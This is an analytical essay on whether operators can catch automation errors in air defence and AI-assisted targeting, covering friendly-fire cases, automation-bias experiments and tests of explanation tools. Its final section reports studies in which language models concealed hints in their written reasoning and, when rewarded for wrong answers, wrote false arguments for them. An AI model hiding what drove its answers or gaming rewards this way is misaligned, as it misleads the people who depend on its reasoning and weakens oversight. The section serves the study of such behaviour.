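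His account is second-hand, but the published findings support part of it, describing failures to display the newest type of IFF reply. If he is right about the button, the operator had diagnosed the error and reasonably believed that he had told everyone. A spoken warning would have bypassed the fault. Eyer also says that the ship's missile system automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. Faulty IFF would then disable both the label and this safeguard, and a crew that relied on the safeguard might be more willing to shoot.

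The simplest remedy in this case would have been for the outgoing shift to tell the incoming one, in a sentence, that the IFF was unreliable. Repairing the software took time and money, and the group could not quickly make up for months of missed training. A warning on the screen would have been safer than a spoken one, because it would not have depended on anyone remembering to mention the problem at the end of a shift.

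### Kuwait's downing of American F-15Es

In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. Sources cited in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* said that one of the pilots was shot down again over Iran about a month later. The Kuwaiti incident is evidence that friendly fire remains a danger in crowded airspace. But no public inquiry has established that automation played any part in it, so it cannot yet support any claim about what operators understood.

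### AI targeting in the Iran war

Patriot and Aegis mostly help crews decide about objects already flying towards them. The targeting aids that American forces used against Iran in 2026 are used earlier, when planners choose what to attack. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the Maven Smart System helped generate and prioritise targets at a pace that would have been inconceivable five years earlier. Palantir built Maven, and the version used in the war ran Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic.

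Maven's users, unlike an air defence crew, can often set a doubtful target aside. Whether they do depends on what the system shows them, how long they have for each target, and whether anyone has taught them where it tends to fail. Public accounts of the war give little information about these conditions. They establish that Maven was fast, but not whether it showed its users the original images and the age of every report or little more than a ranked list.

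Proposing targets faster can leave less time to review each one, even if nobody intends that. Suppose 20 analysts each spend 12 hours a day checking targets, or 14,400 minutes in total. If a system proposes 600 targets a day, they have 24 minutes for each. If it proposes 6,000 and the staff stays the same, they have 2.4 minutes. These numbers are invented, but a force that wanted to keep its standard of review would have to add analysts as fast as it added targets.

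Summers argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight at such speeds, and should redesign it by agreeing now which judgments must remain human. He gives the example of British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Both judgments depend on correct identification of the target. If software marks a clinic as a command post and nobody notices, both advisers may assess the strike as if it would hit a command post. So a redesign that protects legal and political judgment would also have to protect the work of verifying targets.

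A second AI tool in the war warned aircrews about Iranian threats. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described it to the Senate in May 2026 (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Top Secret intelligence used to take 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit. Software "bots" now convert it to a lower classification and deliver it in two or three seconds, with people "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time".

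Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft. This is plausible, since a warning half an hour old may be useless. But a supervisor cannot check each message in two or three seconds, and aircrew who receive only the converted version may have no way to compare it with the original. If the software dropped a qualification or misplaced a missile battery, the warning would look just like a correct one. Conley's claim is about the tool's average benefit, so it could be true even if no one ever caught such an error.

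### The school at Minab

A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab during the war drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their general warning does not establish how the school came to be hit.

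Official and well-sourced public accounts have not established what part AI played at Minab, if it played any. American forces used Maven in the war, but that does not mean Maven proposed this target. An old map or a wrong database entry could lead planners to attack a school without any AI, and an AI system could also pass on such an error. The public can learn about operators' understanding from this strike only if investigators publish what the reviewers saw, whether it included signs of a school, and how long they looked.

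### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, addresses several weaknesses that these cases exposed. It requires clear feedback on system status, which the watch on the Gettysburg plainly lacked, at least about its IFF. It also requires training on a system's limits, and DOT&E repeatedly found similar training inadequate for Patriot crews. The directive's explainability rule would help a crew less, because a system might satisfy it if an engineer could reconstruct an error a month later.

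The directive also concerns weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets for people to approve seems to fall outside its main requirements. Maven could therefore influence thousands of decisions without having to meet the standard for operators' understanding that applies to a single autonomous weapon.

These rules may already have changed, because the president ordered an update in June 2026 that was due by 3 September. The update could strengthen or weaken the requirements on training and explanation, so the 2023 wording is no longer a reliable guide to policy in late 2026.

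### What service experience leaves out

Much of the best evidence about crews is secret. DOT&E put its full results for PDB-8 into a classified report in April 2018. According to Breaking Defense, the Gettysburg investigation was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released together. Readers can learn that the crew relied too much on technology, but they cannot see the display the crew was using. The redactions may keep an enemy from learning about real weaknesses, but they also keep outside researchers from determining whether the crew misunderstood the system or the screen presented information poorly. Other crews cannot learn the redacted details unless the Navy briefs them separately.

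The published cases are also mostly ones that ended badly. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns and the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. None of these cases shows how often crews catch a false label. For Maven, the missing figures are the number of wrong recommendations and the share that analysts rejected.

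Tests cannot easily fill this gap for rare errors. If a system mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000, a test with 200 friendly flights has about a 98 per cent chance of not producing the error. The large exercises with many aircraft that DOT&E requested would be more likely to reveal it.

Near misses in service could supply some of the missing cases, but they often become public by accident. Business Insider recounts that in February 2024 the crew of a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone they had mistaken for a threat. The missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. If the crew had recognised the drone a few seconds before firing, there might have been no public record of the incident.

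## Laboratory experiments on noticing automation failures

In a laboratory, researchers can cause failures and count how many people notice, which nobody can do for the wrong labels crews encounter in service. In the experiments below, people used an automated aid that sometimes failed without warning and never explained its output. Explanation tools and training are worth having only if they improve on these results.

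### Complacency

Investigators had long blamed some aircraft incidents on "complacency", but nobody had properly measured its effects. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while the automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer drifted off centre. The automation usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge.

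For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of the group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For another group, its reliability alternated between these two levels. Everyone knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

From the second block onwards, people with the steady automation caught significantly fewer of the faults it missed. The group with the changing automation was catching more than 80 per cent of them after the fourth block, while the steady group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

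Whether the automation missed two faults per block or seven made no significant difference to the steady group. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency caused the complacency, because people who see a machine behave the same way each time settle early on a view of it. Perrow similarly describes operators who commit to an account of events and stop treating it as a guess.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. The difference in how well people caught failures under steady and changing automation reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had no task except watching the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability no longer mattered. This suggests a simple remedy: give one crew member nothing to do but monitor.

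The remedy would work less well for a crew with a false track. Participants who looked at the right gauge could see that the pointer was off centre, regardless of the green light, but an operator cannot tell that a missile symbol is wrong by looking at it longer, unless another display contradicts it.

The experiment also shows that an average score reveals little about how well participants catch the automation's failures. If the automation catches 14 of 16 faults, the team scores 87.5 per cent even when the participant notices none of the faults it misses. Noticing half of them raises the score only to about 94 per cent.

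### Taking over after a breakdown

A person who notices a failure may still handle it badly if they have lost track of events. Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is happening "situation awareness", and describe someone who has lost it by leaving the work to a machine as "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem using a navigation task and an expert system, an older kind of AI that applied rules taken from human specialists. After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking, since people who only watch decisions take in less than those who make them.

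The loss may take time to develop. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants handed one of three tasks to the automation for ten minutes and then took it back. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance. Participants missed many small irregularities while the automation was running, and reported only a quarter of those in the fuel task. But the researchers deliberately did not ask about irregularities after every block, so participants may have noticed some and forgotten them.

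A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. It ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether performance followed the same order. It measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from +1, when two rankings match, to −1, when one reverses the other. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Three systems make three pairs, so if the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

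| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help in normal operation and hurt after a breakdown. The situation awareness result is less consistent than the average suggests. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The method used only rankings, so it cannot show how large any of these effects were.

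The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this step, the average tau was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. In air defence, the equivalent step would be from a system that labels a track to one that also decides to fire at it. The −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four had no result for performance after a breakdown, so it is weaker support for keeping the firing decision with the crew than it looks.

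"Breakdown" here also means only that the automation stopped completely and people had to do its work themselves. In 2003, Patriot kept running but displayed a missile symbol for a British bomber. A crew that could have taken over smoothly from a computer that had stopped might still have believed that symbol.

### Learning where an aid goes wrong

Experiments on error boundaries more closely resemble the case of a system that keeps working but is sometimes wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the online game from their update experiment. Workers either accepted an AI's advice about an object or had the right answer computed. The adviser, called Marvin, was simulated, and the researchers chose which objects it would get wrong. The correct answers were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves.

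The payments were also the same, with 4 cents gained for accepting right advice and 16 lost for accepting wrong advice. If Marvin is right about a kind of object with probability p, accepting its advice earns on average:

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

Accepting therefore pays only when p is above 0.8. In the update experiment, Marvin's advice was initially right exactly 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who accepted all of it would expect to earn nothing. A worker who knew the error boundary perfectly would accept only the right advice and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

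Workers did learn when Marvin failed, but only after some wrong guesses. Bansal and colleagues traced the choices of one worker whose version of Marvin failed on all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she began rejecting advice on small red circles but went on accepting it on small blue ones, and lost money on those too. She made one more mistake on a red one before working out that colour was irrelevant. Most of her wrong decisions came in about the first 45 rounds. Her early mental model was too narrow, but other people make the opposite mistake and distrust every small object when Marvin fails only on small circles.

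Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible explanations for each mistake. These results probably overstate how well people learn these boundaries, because the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each version of the game. This was meant to remove people who were not trying, but it would also have removed anyone who tried and failed to learn the boundary.

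Workers also learned a boundary more easily when it was consistent, meaning that the aid always failed on one side of it and never on the other, than when the aid failed on, say, 90 per cent of small circles. Real errors can look inconsistent because the machine uses information that the operator cannot see. If a classifier uses details of the radar signal that never reach the screen, two tracks that look identical to the operator may get different labels. From the screen, the operator could then learn at most how often such labels are wrong, and could not tell which labels were wrong.

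In Bansal and colleagues' update experiment, a harmless update might change the AI, Marvin, from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. When an update instead made Marvin fail on objects where workers had learned to trust it, their earnings dropped, then levelled off as they learned where it now failed. Workers could relearn this within a few dozen objects because the game told them immediately whether each decision was right. A crew without that feedback could go on using an outdated mental model for months.

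Learning a boundary is also easier in this game than in service because workers always had a safe alternative. A worker who doubted Marvin could press the compute button and get a perfect answer for a few cents in lost earnings, whereas an air defence crew that doubts a label has no comparable option.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its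 testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on the algorithm most. The predicted chance of changing an answer on its advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the scale, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

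However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. People averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice questions, when guessing would give 2.5. The curve is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about who can catch its errors.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. It measures automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

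These percentages cover trials with right and wrong advice together. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so about half the trials offered no chance to make this error. The rates when the AI was wrong would therefore be roughly 8 and 18 per cent. The study's regression model, which covers only trials with wrong advice, gives almost the same figures. An AI whose wrong advice misleads trained people one time in 12 is still a serious danger if it recommends targets by the hundred.

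Cadets changed their answers less often in general, which by itself would reduce how often they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues found that the two groups rejected right advice at almost the same rate, about 45 per cent of trials, but this count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Otherwise, if only half the trials had right advice, both groups must have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of cadets who scored 77 per cent in practice. The similar rates therefore may not show that the cadets were more discerning rather than just more stubborn.

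The difference may simply reflect guessing, since the comparison group scored only 52 per cent in practice and many of its members may have switched because they were unsure. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets still followed wrong advice less often after adjusting for practice scores. The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may have helped, but their design cannot show this because the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited.

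Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone "extensive testing". The tested adviser was no more likely to be right, because the researchers set its accuracy separately from its description. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as sensible, and it would be in real life, but cadets who relied on the adviser's reputation in the experiment could not discover that it was misleading. A crew that knows its system passed an operational test is in a similar position if conditions have changed since the test.

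### Noticing an error and explaining it

These experiments reward people for different things, and none of them rewards a diagnosis of what has gone wrong with the aid.

| Experiment | What counted as success | What people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, gauges | Pressing the key for the faulty gauge | The gauge itself |
| Endsley and Kiris, navigation | Deciding quickly after the system failed | The navigation problem |
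| Bansal and colleagues, Marvin | Rejecting advice on objects Marvin got wrong | The correct answer, at a cost |
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues, aircraft | Giving the right answer despite wrong advice | The aircraft's shape, briefly |

The gauge experiment required people to notice and locate a fault, but not to work out why the automation had missed it. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' study had to learn a pattern of errors, but the pattern had no underlying cause to discover. In the aircraft task, people could resist wrong advice by relying on what they saw. Some experiments in the meta-analysis measured how long people took to identify faults, but the faults were in the equipment the automation was monitoring. The meta-analysis counted these results as normal performance.

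Noticing that something is wrong is enough only when the operator can safely wait. Alpha Battery's officers had orders to launch, so they also needed the evidence they found in the flight data.

Operators who fail to diagnose a fault can still score well on resisting wrong advice. The Echo Battery officers who ignored all 15 missile tracks would have a perfect record on Kahn and colleagues' measure of automation bias, since they accepted no false label. A fairer test would mix real missile tracks with false ones, count both false labels accepted and correct ones rejected, and ask the crew after each decision whether it thought the track was false, mislabelled or genuine. It would also include several kinds of fault, so that crews could not succeed by learning a single rule.

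Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment measured only what happens when an aid gives wrong advice, not when it fails to warn. The gauge experiment measured the second kind of failure. A crew faces both, because a classifier can mistake an airliner for a missile or a missile for an airliner.

### From students and scripted failures to weapon crews

Researchers make automation fail often in these experiments because rare failures would take too long to observe. In Parasuraman's experiment, the gauges went wrong 96 times an hour, and the researchers made the automation miss at least 12 of those faults. If it had missed only one fault in a thousand, each participant would have needed more than ten hours to encounter one miss, and observing 100 misses would have taken over 1,000 hours of testing.

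People probably notice rare failures less often than frequent ones. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to remain a problem even with automation that was 99 per cent reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. But the gauge experiment found no difference between people who faced two misses per block and those who faced seven, so there is no trend to extrapolate from it to one miss a month.

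Training and experience might help crews, but the experiments provide little evidence on this. Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students and only three used experts. Expertise did not noticeably change the trade-off between normal performance and performance after a breakdown, but three experiments are too few to rule out a benefit. In recent work, the participants closest to soldiers were the West Point cadets, who were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit.

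None of the wrong advice in these experiments came from a current AI model either. Marvin followed a rule its designers had chosen, and the researchers scripted the adviser in the aircraft task. This makes the experiments easy to interpret, but real classifiers may fail in patterns no experimenter would think of. Little research has compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people who must catch them, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for a human factors conference.

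Most of these experiments also tested people alone, whereas weapon crews work in teams. A second person can catch what the first missed, but the battery crews that reported matching tracks in 2003 made one another more confident in a mistake.

In a reply to Kaber, whose experiments form part of the meta-analysis, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They agree with Perrow that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree, and they would rather study complex systems directly. Their doubt goes somewhat too far. Limited attention and poor feedback affect people in a control room as well as in a laboratory, so the experiments can identify conditions that make failures hard to notice. The detection rates measured in the experiments are much less likely to carry over to complex workplaces.

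Armed forces could measure those rates themselves by inserting one false label, without warning, into a long exercise that also contains real threats. Each crew would meet the failure for the first time, as it would in war. The estimate would be rough at first. If 15 of 30 crews caught the false label, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two-thirds.

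## Whether explanation tools report what a model actually did

None of the aids in those experiments explained their output. Developers have built many tools to explain learned systems, but a crew can rely on such a tool only if its explanations are faithful to what the system actually did. Researchers can test this before involving any users by changing the model or its input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should.

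### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly led to a label. The simplest kind uses gradients. Suppose a classifier gives an aerial photograph a score for "launcher". For each pixel, the tool calculates how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. If the model were a weighted sum of two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients would be the weights w₁ and w₂, and the explanation would be complete. In a deep network, the gradients describe only how the score responds to tiny changes in that one photograph.

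Gradients mislead when a score has levelled off. If a score rises in step with an input until both reach 1, then stays there as the input grows, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, although the input produced the whole score. A method called Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplies that average by the total change in the input. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1, the correct amount. But a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the photograph has not changed, so it gets no credit, even if the model identified the vehicle by its black launch tubes.

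Grad-CAM, another common method, builds its map from a late layer of the network, where each cell summarises a patch of the image. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used it on a network in which each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels. The maps showed which part of the hand mattered but could not separate the fingers. In an aerial photograph, a lorry 16 pixels long could fit inside one cell, and the map would then not show whether the network had responded to the lorry's launch tubes or to the road under it.

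### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that other researchers still use. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and redrew the heat map each time. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a faithful map should change completely. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

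When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should if they depend on what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, drew almost the same map as before. With Integrated Gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the label and which against it, but people could still make out the bird in the test picture because the method multiplies the gradients by the image's own pixel values. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures. An operator who sees a launcher outlined on the screen may therefore be seeing shapes from the photograph rather than what the network based its answer on.

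*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. The objection weakens the case against particular methods, but it does not make the check harder to pass. A map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

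By 2026 the randomisation check had become fairly routine, and the sign language maps passed it. Many researchers now also use deletion tests, in which they remove the parts of an image that a map marks as most important and measure how quickly the network's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heat-map methods this way on a network that classified breast scans. Lower scores mean that confidence fell faster. When they blacked out parts of the scan, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order 0.355, so the maps seemed nearly worthless. When they made the network ignore the same parts instead, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512.

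The blacked-out scans probably looked so unlike the training data that the network's confidence collapsed whichever pixels the researchers removed. The ranking of the two best methods also changed with how the researchers removed pixels. A force choosing a tool by its faithfulness score would therefore need to know how the testers obtained that score. It could not rely on how convincing the maps look instead, because most of the maps designed to explain a particular label marked the tumour in cancer cases but still scored very differently. The study covers one network, which was right only 57 per cent of the time, although Poolpol and colleagues point out that an explanation should be faithful to a poor model too.

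### Cues that nobody suspected

A crew seldom knows in advance which irrelevant detail a network has learned to use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately added such details to training images. For one task, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children below puberty and trained networks to estimate age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays made the network label them "pre-puberty" more than 85 per cent of the time. They then scored each heat map on its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

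On the X-rays, the four methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 when the network relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 when it did not. On photographs of dogs, the difference nearly disappeared. Plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that did not, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the network had used it. The methods also worked poorly with a blurred background, which has no obvious shape to highlight. When the researchers examined only images without the planted detail, the maps gave no conclusive sign that the network depended on it.

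The tools worked best when someone already suspected the right cue and chose images containing it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded, more hopefully, that some tools may reveal cues no one suspected. Its method compares explanations from networks that depend on a cue with explanations from networks that don't. A developer can train a second network for that comparison, but a crew has only the network in its weapon.

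### Dividing credit among measurements

A radar track has no pixels to colour, only measurements such as speed and angle of descent. Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among such inputs. The best-known approach comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way in 1953 to share a group's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the features in the set S, and let d be the number of features in the full set N. The share of feature i is:

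φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. In words, the tool adds the feature to every possible combination of the others, records how much the output changes, and takes a weighted average. Suppose a classifier produces these scores for "missile":

| Measurements available | Missile score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Speed only | 0.30 |
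| Descent only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

With two features, each weight is ½. The shares are:

Speed: ½ (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.45

Descent: ½ (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.35

Together they account for the whole rise of 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90.

The arithmetic is exact, but "speed only" is ambiguous. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the tool has to fill in a value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common ways to do this. One inserts values from reference cases, and the other averages the model's output over cases that share the known measurement. The two methods give the same result only when the inputs are independent of each other.

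The choice can change the explanation greatly. A model that uses speed alone might score this track 0.90, against an average of 0.10. With reference values, speed gets 0.80 and descent gets nothing. But steeply falling objects are usually fast, so the average score among them might be 0.70. If the tool averages over similar cases, descent gets ½ (0.70 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.30 and speed gets only 0.50. An operator who rechecked the angle of descent would be checking a measurement the model never used. Reference values avoid this error but may give the model impossible inputs, such as a missile's speed combined with an airliner's level flight, and its output for those may mean little.

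Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of features, so 20 features require 2²⁰ scores, or about a million. SHAP tools estimate the values from a sample of these combinations or exploit the structure of particular models. LIME, another method, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

*XAI-Units* (2025) tested explanation tools on small models whose correct explanations the researchers knew. All of the tools did well on simple weighted sums. LIME and KernelSHAP, the sampling version of SHAP, tended to do worse on strongly non-linear models. Gradient methods could fail when two features conflicted, because the gradient fell to zero and neither feature got credit. An air-defence crew would most want to know about this kind of conflict, which might arise when a track's speed suggests a missile but its IFF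 reply suggests a friend.

### When tools disagree

Different tools can give different reasons for the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had met this problem in their daily work. It also compared six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean both methods ranked the features in the same order. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

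Work from 2026 better explains when this happens but has not eliminated it. *XALIGN* (2026) found that two versions of SHAP and LIME sometimes gave opposite answers about whether a feature counted for or against an output. It suggests this may happen where features interact or where the model had little training data. LIME can also explain the same case differently from one run to the next, since it draws new random copies each time. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's explanations of a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's did. The researchers also grouped people's ages into bands and tested whether larger changes in the model's output came with larger changes in the credit given to age. The correlation was 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP and about 0.10 for LIME.

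*XALIGN* proposes treating disagreement between explanation methods as a reason to investigate and agreement as modest evidence that an explanation is sound. This is sensible for an analyst with time. But KernelSHAP and LIME both alter the input and rerun the model, so they may agree because they share an error. Similarly, the Patriot batteries that confirmed one another's false track shared a type of radar.

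### Counterfactuals, confidence scores and warnings

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have changed the label. For example, a radar track might have been labelled "aircraft" if its speed had been 340 metres per second instead of 360. Anyone can check this by running the altered track through the model, so the explanation is faithful to the model in a way that a heat map may not be. It could also help a crew judge how far to trust a label. If the radar's speed readings can be wrong by 30 metres per second, a label that changes with a difference of 20 is fragile.

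However, one label has many counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would have produced a different label. A tool may report a change in speed and leave out an equally small change in heading that would have had the same effect. In photographs, the smallest such change is often scattered across many pixels and too faint for anyone to see, so an operator has nothing to check.

A confidence score comes from the classifier itself. The network computes a raw score z for each class and usually turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

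pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If "missile" has a raw score of 3 and "aircraft" has 0, the missile's probability is e³ / (e³ + 1), about 95 per cent. The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent across the classes the developers chose, so a false track caused by radar interference would still have its probability split between missile and aircraft. A strange input does not necessarily lower the confidence. If the raw scores grow in proportion to the measurements, a track with measurements twice as extreme gets 6 and 0, and the confidence rises to 99.8 per cent.

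Developers can adjust the scores so that labels with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time in tests, but this may not hold elsewhere. If half the test tracks were missiles, a score of 95 per cent means that the evidence favours a missile by 19 to 1. Over Iraq in 2003, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile that Patriot engaged. If the odds of a missile were 1 to 4,000 before the evidence, the same evidence would raise the chance of a missile to only about 0.5 per cent.

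An out-of-distribution warning tool measures how much an input differs from the training data. In a simple version, the training tracks descend at an average of 100 metres per second with a standard deviation of 20, and the tool warns about any track more than three standard deviations from that average. A track descending at 180 metres per second is four standard deviations away, so it sets off the warning. Practical tools combine many measurements, often values computed inside the network, which can't reveal any difference that the network has discarded.

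These warnings directly target distribution shift, but the system may still label an unfamiliar input correctly. A new type of enemy missile might set off the same warning as a damaged friendly aircraft. The Tornado shot down in 2003 was an ordinary jet descending towards its base, so it might not have set off a warning.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a heat map, this text can affect the result, because the model generates each new word from the words before it. But much of the computation never appears in the text.

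In 2025 Anthropic tested whether two models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. After confirming that a model had used a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Explanations that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so brevity did not cause the omissions. Further training on hard problems made Claude mention the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

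In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers over 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned this in less than 2 per cent of cases. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer.

Suppose an intelligence file contains a note from one informant who suspects that a building is a command post. A language model labels the building a command post because of the note, but writes a three-paragraph explanation about vehicles and antennas that never mentions it. An analyst might take the explanation as independent confirmation of the informant's suspicion, when it only makes that suspicion more persuasive.

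Anthropic acknowledged that its quizzes were artificial and may have been too easy to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down what it is really using. The percentages are also rough because they depend on who judges whether a reply relied on a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. On ordinary test questions, models sometimes argued for the same answer to questions that contradicted each other. It also found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful, though not completely. *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing later tests, notes that a model's writing can seem faithful while the model remains hard to monitor because it omits a key factor.

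Training can make a model leave more out of its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, the share of shortcuts left unstated rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

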